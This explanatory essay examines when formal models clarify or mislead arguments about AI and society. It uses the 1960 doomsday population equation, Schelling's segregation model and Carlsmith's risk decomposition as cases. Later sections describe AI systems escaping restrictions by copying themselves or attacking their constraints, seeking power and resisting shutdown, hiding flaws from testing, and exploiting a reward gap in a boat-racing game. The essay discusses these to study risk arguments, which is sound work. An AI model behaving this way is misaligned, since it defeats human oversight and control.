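# When formal models clarify arguments about AI and society, and when they mislead

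## What is a formal model of society, and what can it do for an argument?

A formal model is a description of part of the world in equations or code, from which its user derives conclusions. Demographers use formal models to project populations, and economists use them to study growth. People who argue about artificial intelligence also use them, for example to estimate the chance of a catastrophe or to predict when a machine will be able to do a programmer's work. An argument written as an equation is precise enough for other people to check, but that precision can also lead readers to trust the conclusion more than the premises justify.

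*Doomsday* (Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), a paper about population, shows both effects. It fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population covering roughly two thousand years. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. That day has now passed, with around 8.3 billion people alive, according to the United Nations figure given a month earlier in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026).

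### A growth rate that grows

Heinz von Foerster was a physicist at the University of Illinois and a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. He and his two students began from the standard equation for a population:

dN/dt = aN

Here N is the number of people and a is the growth rate, meaning births minus deaths per person per year. If a stays fixed, N grows exponentially, like the bacteria in *News just in* (Hart, 2026), which double every few hours in a warm dish with unlimited food. An exponential curve gets very large but stays finite at every date. Demographers often had the growth rate fall as N rose, because crowding brings competition for food. That gives the S-shaped logistic curve, which levels off.

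Von Foerster and his students made a rise with N. Their reason was that people, unlike fruit flies, can talk. A species that communicates can join forces against nature, so more people might mean a stronger coalition, better living conditions and faster growth. In symbols:

a = a₀ × N^(1/k)

Solving the two equations together gives the population at any date t:

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

The authors then used the method of least squares, which picks the curve with the smallest total of squared misses, to find the three unknown numbers. They got

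N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

with a typical miss of about 7 percent.

The infinity comes from the rule that the growth rate rises with size. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) gives a simple way to see why. Since k is almost 1, we can treat it as 1. The growth rate is then proportional to N, so dN/dt = N²/K. The rate of change of 1/N is −(dN/dt)/N², which equals −1/K, a constant. So 1/N falls in a straight line and reaches zero on a definite date, at which point N is infinite. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity.

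Doubling times give the same result without calculus. On this curve, each doubling takes about half the time left before the end of 2026. At the start of 1960, 67 years were left, so the next doubling would take about 33 years, the one after that 17, then 8, then 4, with infinitely many doublings before the end of 2026. Shendruk (2026) calculates in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the population would be doubling every five years by 2016. By the end of 2025, it would be doubling every six months.

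| Start of year | Population on the curve | Growth rate on the curve | Actual population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 1.5% a year | about 3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 3.7% a year | about 6 billion |
| 2025 | 96 billion | 53% a year | about 8.2 billion |

The exact day, 13 November, was partly a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen pointed out in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026). The original paper's margin of error on the date was five and a half years either way.

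### Which assumption failed, and when

The central premise, that a bigger population grows faster, failed. World population growth peaked at about 2.1 percent a year in 1968, eight years after the paper came out, and then began to fall. On the paper's curve, it would have kept climbing, to 2.9 percent by 1993 and 3.7 percent by 2000. Cohen explained to Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children."

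The model's population totals took much longer to go wrong. Through the 1970s and 1980s the equation beat most demographers' projections, according to *1960 Science paper predicted human population doomsday on Nov 13, 2026* (bdnews24.com, 2026), which summarises a report in The Independent. The real population did not start to fall below the curve until around 1993, because it was already some 200 million above the curve in 1960 and grew faster than the curve during the 1960s. Anyone who checked only the total would have thought the model was accurate for about twenty years after its main assumption had failed.

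Yakovenko examined population estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that the hyperbola (the type of curve in the 1960 paper) holds only from about 1700 to 2000. Growth followed a much flatter curve before 1700, and its speed roughly quadrupled around then, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. This weakens the claim to have found a law covering two millennia. A backcast runs a model backwards to test whether it reproduces the known past. For the time of Christ, the 1960 equation gives 95 million people, while Yakovenko's fit to modern estimates gives about 190 million.

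If anything, his end date of 2000 is too late. Yakovenko's own hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2030, gives 8.5 billion people for the year 2000, about two and a half billion too many. The gap is hard to see on his graph because he plots 1/N, which squeezes large populations together near the bottom. He then adds a term that keeps 1/N above zero, which replaces the infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. The United Nations expects the peak in the mid-2080s. The 2030 peak also comes from extrapolating a curve, and the first curve's error is a reason to be cautious about the date.

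### The vocabulary of modelling

A *parameter* is a number that the modeller must supply, such as t₀, K and k in the doomsday equation. A *functional form* is the type of curve or equation that links two quantities. Von Foerster and his students linked population to its growth rate with a rising power law, whereas the logistic model uses a falling straight line. A *structural assumption* is a choice about which quantities a model contains and how they connect. The doomsday equation makes growth depend only on population size, so it omits contraception, schooling and what women want.

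The date 2026.87 is a *point estimate*, a single number standing for an uncertain quantity. A *distribution* gives a range of values and a weight for each, and the paper's "plus or minus 5.5 years" partly specifies one. In a *Monte Carlo simulation*, a computer runs the model thousands of times, drawing a new random value for every uncertain parameter from its distribution, and tallies the results into a distribution. *Sensitivity analysis* means changing a model's inputs or structure to see how much the conclusion changes.

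The doomsday equation is a good example for these last two. Shifting the date of infinity within its margin of error, with the other parameters fixed, changes the curve's population only slightly for 1960 but enormously close to the singularity. The 1960 population ranges from 2.6 to 3.0 billion. For the start of 2025, the latest date gives 25 billion people, while with the earliest date the population has already become infinite.

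Suppose a Monte Carlo simulation treats the 5.5 years as the standard deviation of a bell curve. In more than a third of the draws, the population becomes infinite before the start of 2025. Only about one draw in ten thousand gives a population as low as the real one. The simulation would have looked careful and modest, but it would have almost ruled out what happened, because every draw assumes that growth speeds up as the population gets larger.

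Changing the functional form affects the answer far more. If the population starts at the curve's 1960 value of 2.8 billion and keeps growing at the curve's 1960 rate of 1.5 percent a year, the projection for 2025 drops from 96 billion to 7.3 billion, within about a tenth of the actual population.

Checking how well the curve fitted past data would not have revealed the problem, either. Yakovenko describes an earlier study in which Johansen and Sornette fitted the same type of curve to data up to 2000, with the singularity set at 2030, 2040 or 2050. All three curves fitted decently.

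### What a model can do in an argument

A model can be used to check whether a conclusion follows from its premises, show that something is possible, set a bound, locate a disagreement, forecast a number, or compare policies. A model that is good for one of these purposes can be useless for another. The doomsday equation, for example, has a very uneven record across all six.

The model still works as a check on reasoning. Many people would agree that more people means more ideas, and that more ideas means faster growth, but far fewer would notice that if the growth rate keeps rising in proportion to population, the population becomes infinite on a particular date. The derivation shows this, so anyone who finds the conclusion absurd knows that at least one premise must be wrong. The paper's subtitle rightly made the prediction conditional on growth continuing as it had for the past two thousand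 years.

A derivation can be sound and still be a poor guide to what will happen. In the post *Inflaming population decline with math (generations bonus edition)*, Philip Cohen (2026) discusses a campaigner's claim that at current birth rates a hundred South Koreans will have only six great-grandchildren. The arithmetic is right. Fifty couples with 0.8 children each have 40 children, who have 16, who have about 6. Cohen accepts this but objects to its use, because generations exist in families and a population contains many of them at once. The claim moves from "if this continues" to "this is coming", as doomsday predictions about population growth do.

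A model needs a coherent mechanism but hardly any data to show that something is possible. In 1960, optimists and pessimists about population were arguing mostly about food. Von Foerster and colleagues described a population that always feeds itself but runs out of room: "They will be squeezed to death." Their model added this possibility to the debate but gave no reason to think it likely.

Setting a bound takes only one assumption that nobody would dispute. Demographers at the time pointed out that the human population cannot double in less than the nine months it takes to produce a baby, according to an October 2026 account by *Science*'s news staff, preserved in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026). This limit rules out an infinite population. But the fitted curve does not break the limit until the middle of 2025, by which time it has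 passed 100 billion people, so the objection, though unanswerable, would not have helped someone planning schools for 1995.

Equations are most useful for locating a disagreement. In the logistic model, the growth rate falls as population rises, while in the simple hyperbolic model it rises. Much of the quarrel between von Foerster and followers of Malthus, who expected famine or disease to check growth, is over which of these happens. People could measure this, and they found that from the late 1960s the growth rate was falling while the population rose.

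The equation forecast better than its critics expected. In 1962 the public health expert Harold Dorn predicted that events would show it to be unreliable in record time, but it held up for about thirty years. Gilman (2026), in *The Future Has No Data*, argues that any projection more than a few decades ahead must assume what women not yet born will decide about having children, and concludes that such projections are ideology, not science. That conclusion seems too strong, since a projection can state its assumptions and show what follows from others. But his point about the unborn fits this case well, because the equation worked for about one generation, while most of the people who would become parents were already alive.

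The model could not compare policies. The paper advised cutting the birth rate by about half to keep the population constant, but that advice comes from its simple first equation, with births set equal to deaths, not from the hyperbola. The birth rate is now slightly under half its 1960 level, and the population is still growing, partly because people live longer. To help choose between a tax on large families and better access to contraception, a model must describe how each would change births, and this one doesn't. A woman from Wolfville, Nova Scotia, noticed the gap within weeks. In a letter that MacEachern (2026) found in von Foerster's papers and reports in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, she told him that overpopulation would soon be under control if women could have only the children they wanted, and he wrote back that he agreed.

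Commentators disagree about whether von Foerster meant the equation as a forecast. Rocha, who discussed the paper with him, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that it was a tongue-in-cheek way to urge people to curb population growth before the planet's limits did. The economist Javier Birchenall, writing in *Science* in October 2026, treats it as a failed extrapolation and a cautionary tale. Von Foerster's paper supports both readings. It jokes about space travel, but it also states, with no sign of irony, that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years." According to MacEachern, von Foerster never publicly admitted he was joking, and he once drafted a withering reply to a critical letter before learning that the letter was a joke.

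After a forecast fails, the model's defenders often say it was only an illustration, and that defence deserves little credit. It is more credible for von Foerster than for most, because Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, published when the paper was new, already reported that he did not believe in the date and was using the equation to get attention.

Most quantitative arguments about AI use one of three kinds of formal model. Risk decompositions estimate the chance of an outcome, such as a catastrophe caused by AI, by multiplying the chances of the steps leading to it. Growth models use equations for labour, machines and ideas to work out how AI would affect the economy, and some contain the same kind of feedback as von Foerster's. Timeline models extend trends in computing power or AI performance to estimate when AI will reach some milestone. The scenario *AI 2027* used one with a curve on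 which each doubling comes sooner than the last.

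## How can a valid derivation still mislead?

A derivation is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its assumptions are. The derivation of the doomsday equation is valid, yet the population did not become infinite. Applying a valid derivation's conclusion to the world also requires showing that the assumptions are true, or close enough to true that the conclusion still holds, and mathematics alone cannot show that.

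Sugden (2023) makes a similar point about the standard method in economics, which assumes that each person maximises some objective subject to some constraints. The method has no empirical content until an economist adds a hypothesis about what people want and what limits them.

### Mild preferences and divided cities

Thomas Schelling built one of the most successful simple models in social science to examine how a city can divide by race when nobody wants it to. He presented it in *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971) and again in the book *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (1978), whose version needs only a chessboard, some dimes and some pennies.

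The two kinds of coin alternate across the board, with the four corners empty. Each coin has up to eight neighbours on the squares around it, and it is content if more than a third of them are of its own kind. In the middle of the board, each coin has four neighbours of each kind. Coins at the edges have fewer neighbours but are still content, so full integration meets the condition for every coin.

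Schelling then removed twenty coins at random and put five back on random empty squares. A few coins now had too few neighbours of their own kind, so he moved them to squares where they had enough. When a dime leaves a mixed area, the dimes it leaves behind have one fewer neighbour like themselves, and some of them now have too few. The pennies around its new square gain a neighbour unlike themselves. Each move can therefore cause others, and they continue until the board settles into blocks of dimes and blocks of pennies. In the version that comes with the free modelling program NetLogo, agents that move unless at least 30 percent of their neighbours are like themselves usually end up with around 70 percent.

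This establishes that mild preferences *can* produce strong separation. It is therefore a mistake to conclude, just from seeing a sharply divided city, that its residents must strongly want division, even though coins are not much like people.

Schelling's model does not establish that mild preferences divided any actual city. It contains no rents, incomes, mortgage lenders or violence. Schelling named organised discrimination and economic differences as separate causes and deliberately left them out. A city divided by lenders who refuse mortgages to one group could look just like a city divided by mild preferences, so we cannot identify the cause from a map alone. The cause matters for policy, because a law against discriminatory lending would help in the first city but do little in the second.

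### When several models agree

The result might depend on the chessboard or on the one-third rule. Romans Pancs and Nicolaas Vriend (2007) made agents prefer an even mix to any other, and still got segregation. Modellers call a result *robust* if it still holds after changes like this.

The biologist Richard Levins gave the classic defence of robustness in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). He thought no manageable model of a population could be general, realistic and precise at once, so every modeller has to simplify somewhere. If several models simplify in different places and still share a result, the result probably doesn't come from any one simplification. As he put it, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." His example was three models of evolution in changing environments, all of which implied that uncertainty favours species that can live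 in a broad range of conditions.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober (1993) asked why agreement between models should count as evidence. If we knew that one of the models was true, anything they all implied would also be true. But we usually know that every model is false in some respect, and false models can agree on a false conclusion, which may happen because they share a false assumption.

We can put this in symbols. Let C be what the models have in common, let V₁, V₂ and V₃ be the parts that differ, and let R be the result:

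C and V₁ imply R; C and V₂ imply R; C and V₃ imply R.

Together these show that R follows from C plus any one of the three variations. If the variations cover every possibility, C alone implies R. None of this is a reason to believe C. Levins replied in roughly the same year that robustness was meant to distinguish results due to a plausible shared core from those due to the simplifications.

On that reading, little is left to dispute, and we can use robustness to find which assumption to check. In both Schelling's model and Pancs and Vriend's version, people choose where to live, so the agreement between the two models is not evidence about cities where landlords or banks choose for them. Simulated runs of the doomsday equation would likewise agree only because they share its false premise. The same problem arises when several AI forecasting methods give similar dates.

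### Chameleons

People who cite a model are sometimes less careful about all this than its author was. *Chameleons* (Pfleiderer, 2020) describes how this happens in finance and economics. A model becomes a chameleon when its assumptions have dubious connections to the real world but people apply its conclusions there without enough criticism.

An earlier version of the essay, published in Spanish as *Camaleones* (2014), explains the mechanism in more detail. Pfleiderer starts with what he calls bookshelf models, which show only what follows from a set of assumptions. He doesn't object to these, even when the assumptions were chosen to produce a desired result, provided everyone knows that. Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller's theorem of 1958 lists conditions under which it makes no difference whether a company raises money through debt or shares. The theorem is useful because it points to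 what might make a difference in practice.

A skilled theorist can find assumptions to support a very wide range of results, so the existence of a model is weak evidence for its conclusion. Pfleiderer therefore wants anyone who uses a model for advice to ask first whether its assumptions fit what we already know and whether it leaves out forces that we have good reason to think important. For instance, a model in which all bidders are identical should not guide a government's auction of radio spectrum.

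A chameleon model is treated as advice when people want to act on it and as a mere illustration when someone attacks it, so its assumptions escape scrutiny. *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers* (Foss, 2014) picks out a passage describing how this happens as the essence of the essay it discusses. People first cite the model with the words "Q shows that X." This ought to be shorthand for "under a certain set of assumptions it follows (deductively) that X", but some readers take X as a plausible statement about the world. When a sceptic challenges the assumptions, defenders answer that all models have unrealistic assumptions, or that X stands until data refute it.

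Hatcher and Minford (2023), in *Chameleon models in economics*, object to the filter, arguing that economists should put a model through rigorous empirical tests rather than reject it in advance because its assumptions look wrong. They have a point, since a filter made of existing beliefs will sometimes reject a surprising truth. Pfleiderer partly anticipated this objection with the example of quantum mechanics. Physicists accept it, though it offends common sense, because its predictions hold to many decimal places. Economists rarely have tests that precise, because they would need cases in which one cause varied independently of everything else. Arguments about an AI catastrophe are even harder to test, since nobody can run the event repeatedly and compare the results. I would side with Hatcher and Minford where good tests exist, but without such tests we have to rely mostly on the filter.

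### When the words and the symbols come apart

In *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth* (2015), Paul Romer uses "mathiness" for a fault inside the model itself, where words and symbols are only loosely linked. An author can then prove something about the symbol and leave readers believing something about the word. In good mathematical theory, a word in the text, a symbol in the equations and something measurable all match. In Robert Solow's 1956 growth model, for example, "capital" is a variable, an entry in the national accounts, and a name for physical machines and buildings.

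Romer's targets include a 2010 paper in which Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott add an input to production called "location". Location has no unit of measurement, and nobody can observe it. McGrattan and Prescott simply assert that a country's supply of it is proportional to its population. Romer asks how extra residents who don't work would raise output, and whether a 70-year-old retiree adds as much location as a five-year-old.

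His subtlest example comes from Robert Lucas and Benjamin Moll (2014). They prove that growth settles at a positive rate, given a hard-to-justify assumption about people's initial knowledge. They then offer an alternative in which knowledge starts out limited and new knowledge arrives at an arbitrarily low frequency, and they call the two observationally equivalent. Suppose the long-run rate is 2 percent a year. Growth eventually gets to 2 percent at any fixed frequency, but for any date we pick, however distant, we can choose a frequency so low that growth is still close to zero on that date. The limiting growth rate therefore depends on whether we first let time go to infinity or the frequency go to zero. Since people can only observe growth on particular dates, the two economies are not observationally equivalent.

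Other economists doubt that the label is much use for telling models apart. In *paul romer on mathiness* (2015), Noah Smith argues that all macroeconomic theory is full of mathiness, including most of its best models, and that Solow's model is a rare exception. The political economist Matthew Watson objects to Romer's view of disagreement. Romer treats a decades-long dispute as a sign that some participants have abandoned the norms of science, whereas Watson thinks economic theory has to be plural because people disagree about which institutions they want.

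Economists have also applied the label "mathiness" to both sides of one dispute. Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman (2014) cite a result that if growth halves and the saving rate stays fixed, the ratio of wealth to income doubles. Their saving rate is net, so it excludes spending to replace worn-out capital. Romer, following a critique by Per Krusell and Anthony Smith, gives an example with net saving of 10 percent and depreciation of 3 percent. When growth falls from 3 to 1.5 percent, the ratio does double, but gross saving has to rise from 18 to 25 percent of income. If gross saving stayed at 18 percent, wealth would rise by only a third relative to gross income. Equitable Growth's *The Theory of Growth and Inequality* responds by accusing Krusell and Smith of mathiness instead.

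Both calculations are valid. They differ over which saving rate people keep constant when growth slows, and only evidence about saving can settle that. Checking how each calculation defines "saving rate" makes the disagreement clear. Models of AI need the same check for terms such as "capability" and "research effort".

Sometimes the mathematics has no connection to the claim. *The complex dynamics of wishful thinking* (2013) criticises a theory in psychology that people flourish when their positive emotions outnumber their negative ones by more than about 2.9 to 1. The figure came from equations that a meteorologist had used for convection in fluids, and the critique objects that nobody had justified applying them to emotions. In AI research, *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) points to the paper that introduced Adam, a popular method for training neural networks.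 That paper included a theorem about convex problems, which have a single valley to descend, although it was mainly about problems with many valleys. Other researchers later found that the proof was wrong. Adam still worked well in practice, which suggests that the theorem had given the method little support.

### Models too simple to contain the danger

A model can also mislead by reassuring people. *Extinction Risks from AI*, by Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, examines this problem for a hypothesis it calls Extinction-level Goodhart's Law. Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. The extinction-level version is that almost any goal we could write down for an AI would lead to human extinction if the AI pursued it to the extreme. The paper takes no position on whether this is true, and the version it studies concerns only the limit of unlimited optimisation,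 which real systems may never approach.

The paper explains its method with a story. Alice has built a rocket that points at the Moon and is sure it will land there. Bob says it will miss, because the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. A model for testing Bob's argument can be inaccurate in many ways, but it must let the Moon move. If the Moon stands still in the model, the rocket hits it whether Bob is right or wrong, so the hit is no evidence against him.

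Kovarik and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a four-step argument for the hypothesis. For each step, they identify something a model must contain to test that step.

| Step in the argument | What the model must contain | Example that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| People cannot specify their values perfectly | Concepts such as "human" and "harm" that are not basic building blocks | A model with two actions labelled "help" and "harm" |
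| A badly specified goal gives the AI reasons to disrupt its surroundings | Surroundings that the AI can modify or dismantle almost anywhere | Gather Town, a virtual conference site full of inert objects |
| Extreme disruption kills everyone | Outcomes that represent human extinction | A boat-racing game in which the worst outcome is a crash |
| A powerful AI gets around restrictions | At least one way round them, listed below | A model of Earth built inside the game Minecraft |

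Any one of four features is enough for the last step. The model may contain other agents that respond flexibly and that the AI could use, or it may let the AI copy itself. The restrictions may be physical parts of the environment, so the AI can attack them, or the environment may work in ways its designer did not know about.

Any argument must meet two more conditions. First, the modeller must have tried to make the model reasonably accurate. Chess, for example, is an accurate model of the board game but a poor model of a war between two medieval kingdoms. Second, for a rigorous proof, a team of outstanding experts must be able to find the AI's near-optimal strategies and show that they are near-optimal. The real world meets every condition except this last one, which small toy problems do meet.

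The paper's main worry is that a model rich enough to test the argument may be too complicated to prove anything about, because each required feature makes it harder to analyse. Testing the argument by experiment instead may require building the powerful AI whose safety is in question. The danger, if it exists, might then be "invisible to existing scientific methods."

Suppose an AI divides 90 units of resources between food, housing and clean air, but its designers forgot to include clean air in its goal. If the goal weights food and housing equally and favours balance, the AI's best plan is to give 45 units to each and none to clean air. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2020) analyse a much more general version in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. Like Schelling's chessboard, the example shows what is possible: leaving one valued thing out of a goal can be disastrous for that thing.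 But it can't test whether designers would leave something out, because it assumes they did, or whether an AI would escape its restrictions, because the example includes no restrictions.

The reply that a model is too simple is therefore sometimes correct, but it is easy to abuse. Every model leaves something out, so anyone who believes in a danger can dismiss every reassuring result this way. The reply is reasonable when the missing feature is specific, when we have independent reason to think it exists, and when adding it could change the result. Bob's reply easily meets this standard, since anyone can see that the Moon moves. "The AI would think of something that your model doesn't include" is much weaker, because it would apply to any model.

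The reply also limits what supporters of the extinction argument can claim. A model with a fixed Moon gives Bob's argument no support either, and if no workable model can test the case for extinction, its supporters can't claim mathematical backing for the whole argument. They have to rely on informal reasoning and on evidence about the separate steps. Kovarik and colleagues allow that it might be possible to split the question into independent parts and study each with a manageable model. Some parts can already be tested by experiment. In the boat-racing game, an AI learned to go round in circles, exploiting a gap between its goal and what its designers wanted. This is evidence about the first step, but it is very little evidence about extinction.

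### Do equations impress people who cannot check them?

In *The nonsense math effect* (2012), the mathematician Kimmo Eriksson tested whether meaningless mathematics makes research look better. He recruited 200 American adults online who said they had a postgraduate degree and experience reading research. Each read two real abstracts, one about food-sharing among Torres Strait islanders and one about job seekers with criminal records, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. Eriksson had added a sentence with an equation for a mathematical model of "sequential effects" to the end of one abstract, chosen at random. He had adapted it from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and it made no sense in either abstract.

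| Field of degree | Participants | Average rating advantage for the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | +6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 |
| All | 200 | +4.7 |

The overall effect was statistically significant but modest, at a bit over a fifth of a standard deviation. It was no weaker among people who had read more than 100 research reports than among those who had read 10 to 100. The paper reports no effect among people with medical degrees, but there were only sixteen of them, too few to tell.

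The experiment doesn't show why the groups differed, and Eriksson points out that something other than mathematical training might explain the difference. Readers also learned from the added sentence that a model existed, so some may have rewarded the apparent extra work rather than the equation. That would be fairly reasonable, since readers of an abstract expect the details to come later.

Eriksson's experiment seems to have had no direct replication, and similar studies have had mixed results. Tal and Wansink (2014), in *Blinded with science*, reported that trivial graphs and formulas made advertisements more persuasive. Pierre Dragicevic and Yvonne Jansen could not reproduce the finding in four replications, described in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*. Their results suggest that the chart may have helped people understand how well the advertised drug worked. Earlier studies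 also found that irrelevant neuroscience made explanations more convincing to non-experts, but in the classroom part of *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (2024), students gave their highest ratings to good explanations without it. The evidence that equations impress people regardless of their content is thus suggestive at best, and it would be unfair to assume that anyone persuaded by a model was swayed by its notation.

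### Questions to put to a model

- What does the derivation prove when written out as "if these assumptions hold, then this follows", and which of the assumptions has anyone checked?
- Does the argument need the model to show that something can happen, or that it does happen? Schelling's chessboard is enough for the first and not for the second.
- If several models agree, what do they all assume, and what evidence is there for that assumption apart from the models?
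- Is the model an illustration or a basis for action? It is best to get an answer before criticising the assumptions, so that the answer can't change afterwards.
- Can a reader follow each important word to a symbol, and each symbol to something that people can measure?
- Could the model have given the opposite answer? If the danger cannot occur in it, a safe result is no comfort, and if the danger cannot fail to occur, a disaster is no warning.
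- When a defender or a critic says that the model leaves out something essential, can they name it, show that it exists, and say what result would change their mind?
- Would the argument be any weaker in plain words, with the equations taken out?

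## What happens when the risk of catastrophe is written as a product of steps?

Risk decompositions follow a pattern that an astronomer made famous. In 1961 Frank Drake was organising a small meeting at Green Bank, West Virginia, about listening for radio signals from other civilisations. As an agenda, he wrote down what the participants would need to know to estimate how many civilisations they could hear:

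N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

N is the number of civilisations in our galaxy whose signals we could detect. R is the number of suitable stars that form each year, f_p is the share of them with planets, and n_e is the number of habitable planets per planetary system. Life appears on a share f_l of those planets. It becomes intelligent on a share f_i of the planets with life, and develops detectable technology on a share f_c of the planets with intelligent life. L is the number of years such a civilisation keeps transmitting.

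Each share applies only to the planets that passed the previous step. If f_i were a share of all planets, multiplying the shares would count the rarity of life twice.

The meeting's figures gave values of N as low as 20 and as high as 50 million. Most of that spread came from L, the lifetime of civilisations, which the participants put at anywhere from a thousand to a hundred million years. The equation was nearly useless for estimating N, but it showed them that they most needed to find out how long civilisations last.

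### Six steps to losing control

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith used the same pattern to estimate the chance that people permanently lose control of the world to AI by 2070. He wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. The worry is that an AI system that makes long-term plans would have a reason to acquire money, computing power and influence, because they help with almost any objective, and to resist anyone who tried to stop it.

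The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and understand reasonably well what they would gain by having power over people.

| Premise, by 2070 | Chance, if the earlier premises hold | Chance that all premises so far hold | Chance that the chain stops here |
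|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% | 35% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 13% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 31% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 7% |
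| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 8% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe, meaning it destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% | 0.3% |

The chain fails at the third premise more often than at any other except the first. Carlsmith expects it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances, because developers select systems for their behavior and don't directly control their objectives. But a system only has to behave well in the circumstances it meets, and he finds it much harder to judge how difficult that is. He also expects ordinary testing to expose many problems before deployment, unless the system hides them.

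The fifth figure is low because a trillion dollars is only about six times the damage Hurricane Katrina caused, and Carlsmith thinks people might contain a failure of that size. He says he hadn't thought much about the sixth figure.

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for disasters that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent but left the report's six figures unchanged. Adding just ten points to each of the first five figures more than doubles the product, from 5 percent to 12. He describes the numbers as unstable and says his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

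### What each number assumes

The multiplication is valid only if each chance takes the earlier steps as given. For three events, the rule is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

Carlsmith's 40 percent for the fifth premise is the probability that AI will disempower humanity by 2070, given that AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power. A reader who overlooks that condition might instead estimate the overall probability of disempowerment by 2070, which is about 5 percent on Carlsmith's figures. Entering 5 percent in place of 40 lowers the final product to about 0.6 percent, because it counts the doubts about the first four premises twice.

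Carlsmith assigns an 80 percent chance to the second premise, which is that there will be strong incentives to build APS systems if people can build them. The other 20 percent is mostly for worlds in which collections of specialised systems do the same work without all three properties. Critics have also misread this premise, quoting it as an 80 percent chance that anyone would try to build AI agents. That estimate would be too low, since companies already compete to sell them.

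"Incentive" also does not mean that anybody wants the dangerous property. If people want tables and can only make flammable ones, they have an incentive to make flammable tables. Even on the correct reading, a probability of 80 percent looks low today, but raising it to 100 percent would only increase the product from 5.1 to 6.4 percent.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump a 50 percent chance at each. Multiplying these gives 1 in 64, or about 2 percent, which was Silver's estimate of Trump's chances. The following May, with Trump about to win, Silver wrote that "we basically got the Republican race wrong", as Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reported.

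Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has long warned about AI, took this as an example of what he named the multiple-stage fallacy. He thinks people who multiply stages go wrong in three ways. They don't fully condition each stage on the earlier ones, because it is hard to imagine how much their view of the world would have changed if those had come true. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. And they avoid probabilities close to 0 or 100 percent, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look unlikely. A sceptic who wants a low answer will also be tempted to make the list longer.

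One failed forecast proves little, since things with a 2 percent chance sometimes happen. Better evidence came partway through the race. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed the first four stages, and Silver's method gave him a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave him 74 percent. Some of that gap may reflect news unrelated to the stages. But Silver's last two estimates were supposed to assume that Trump had passed the first four, and on that assumption they were far too low.

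Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later, would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) points out that each of his probabilities was conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, as a footnote had explained. He left out other routes because he thought they were all much less likely than the main one. He also denies wanting a low answer, saying he had set a threshold in advance and would have signed up for cryonics if the product had exceeded it.

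Kaufman concedes that full conditioning is hard. His first version also had so many categories labelled "other" that together they gave a 75 percent chance of failure, which he later corrected. But he thinks the method is good in general, and notes that businesses use it to predict how many people who see an offer will end up buying, which usually works better than guessing the total. I find this only moderately reassuring for AI, because a business can measure how many people drop out at each step, but nobody has a record of trillion-dollar AI accidents and how many of them got worse.

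### From 5 percent to 77

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of MIRI argues that if people try to sound reasonably uncertain about each step, their answers will be near 50 percent, and the product of n steps will be near 1 in 2^n. That is 12.5 percent for three steps and about 1.5 percent for six. Carlsmith's estimate of 5 percent lies between the two, and Soares worries that it came mostly from the method.

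Carlsmith had partly anticipated this with an appendix that compresses the argument into three premises. Soares put his own numbers into that version.

| Premise, given the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Soares | Soares's figure divided by Carlsmith's |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems are possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 1.3 |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 35% | 95% | 2.7 |
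| Deployed unsafe systems cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% | 4.8 |
| Product | about 5% | 77% | 17 |

More than half of the gap, measured by these ratios, comes from the last row. The two men mainly disagree about what happens after people deploy unsafe systems.

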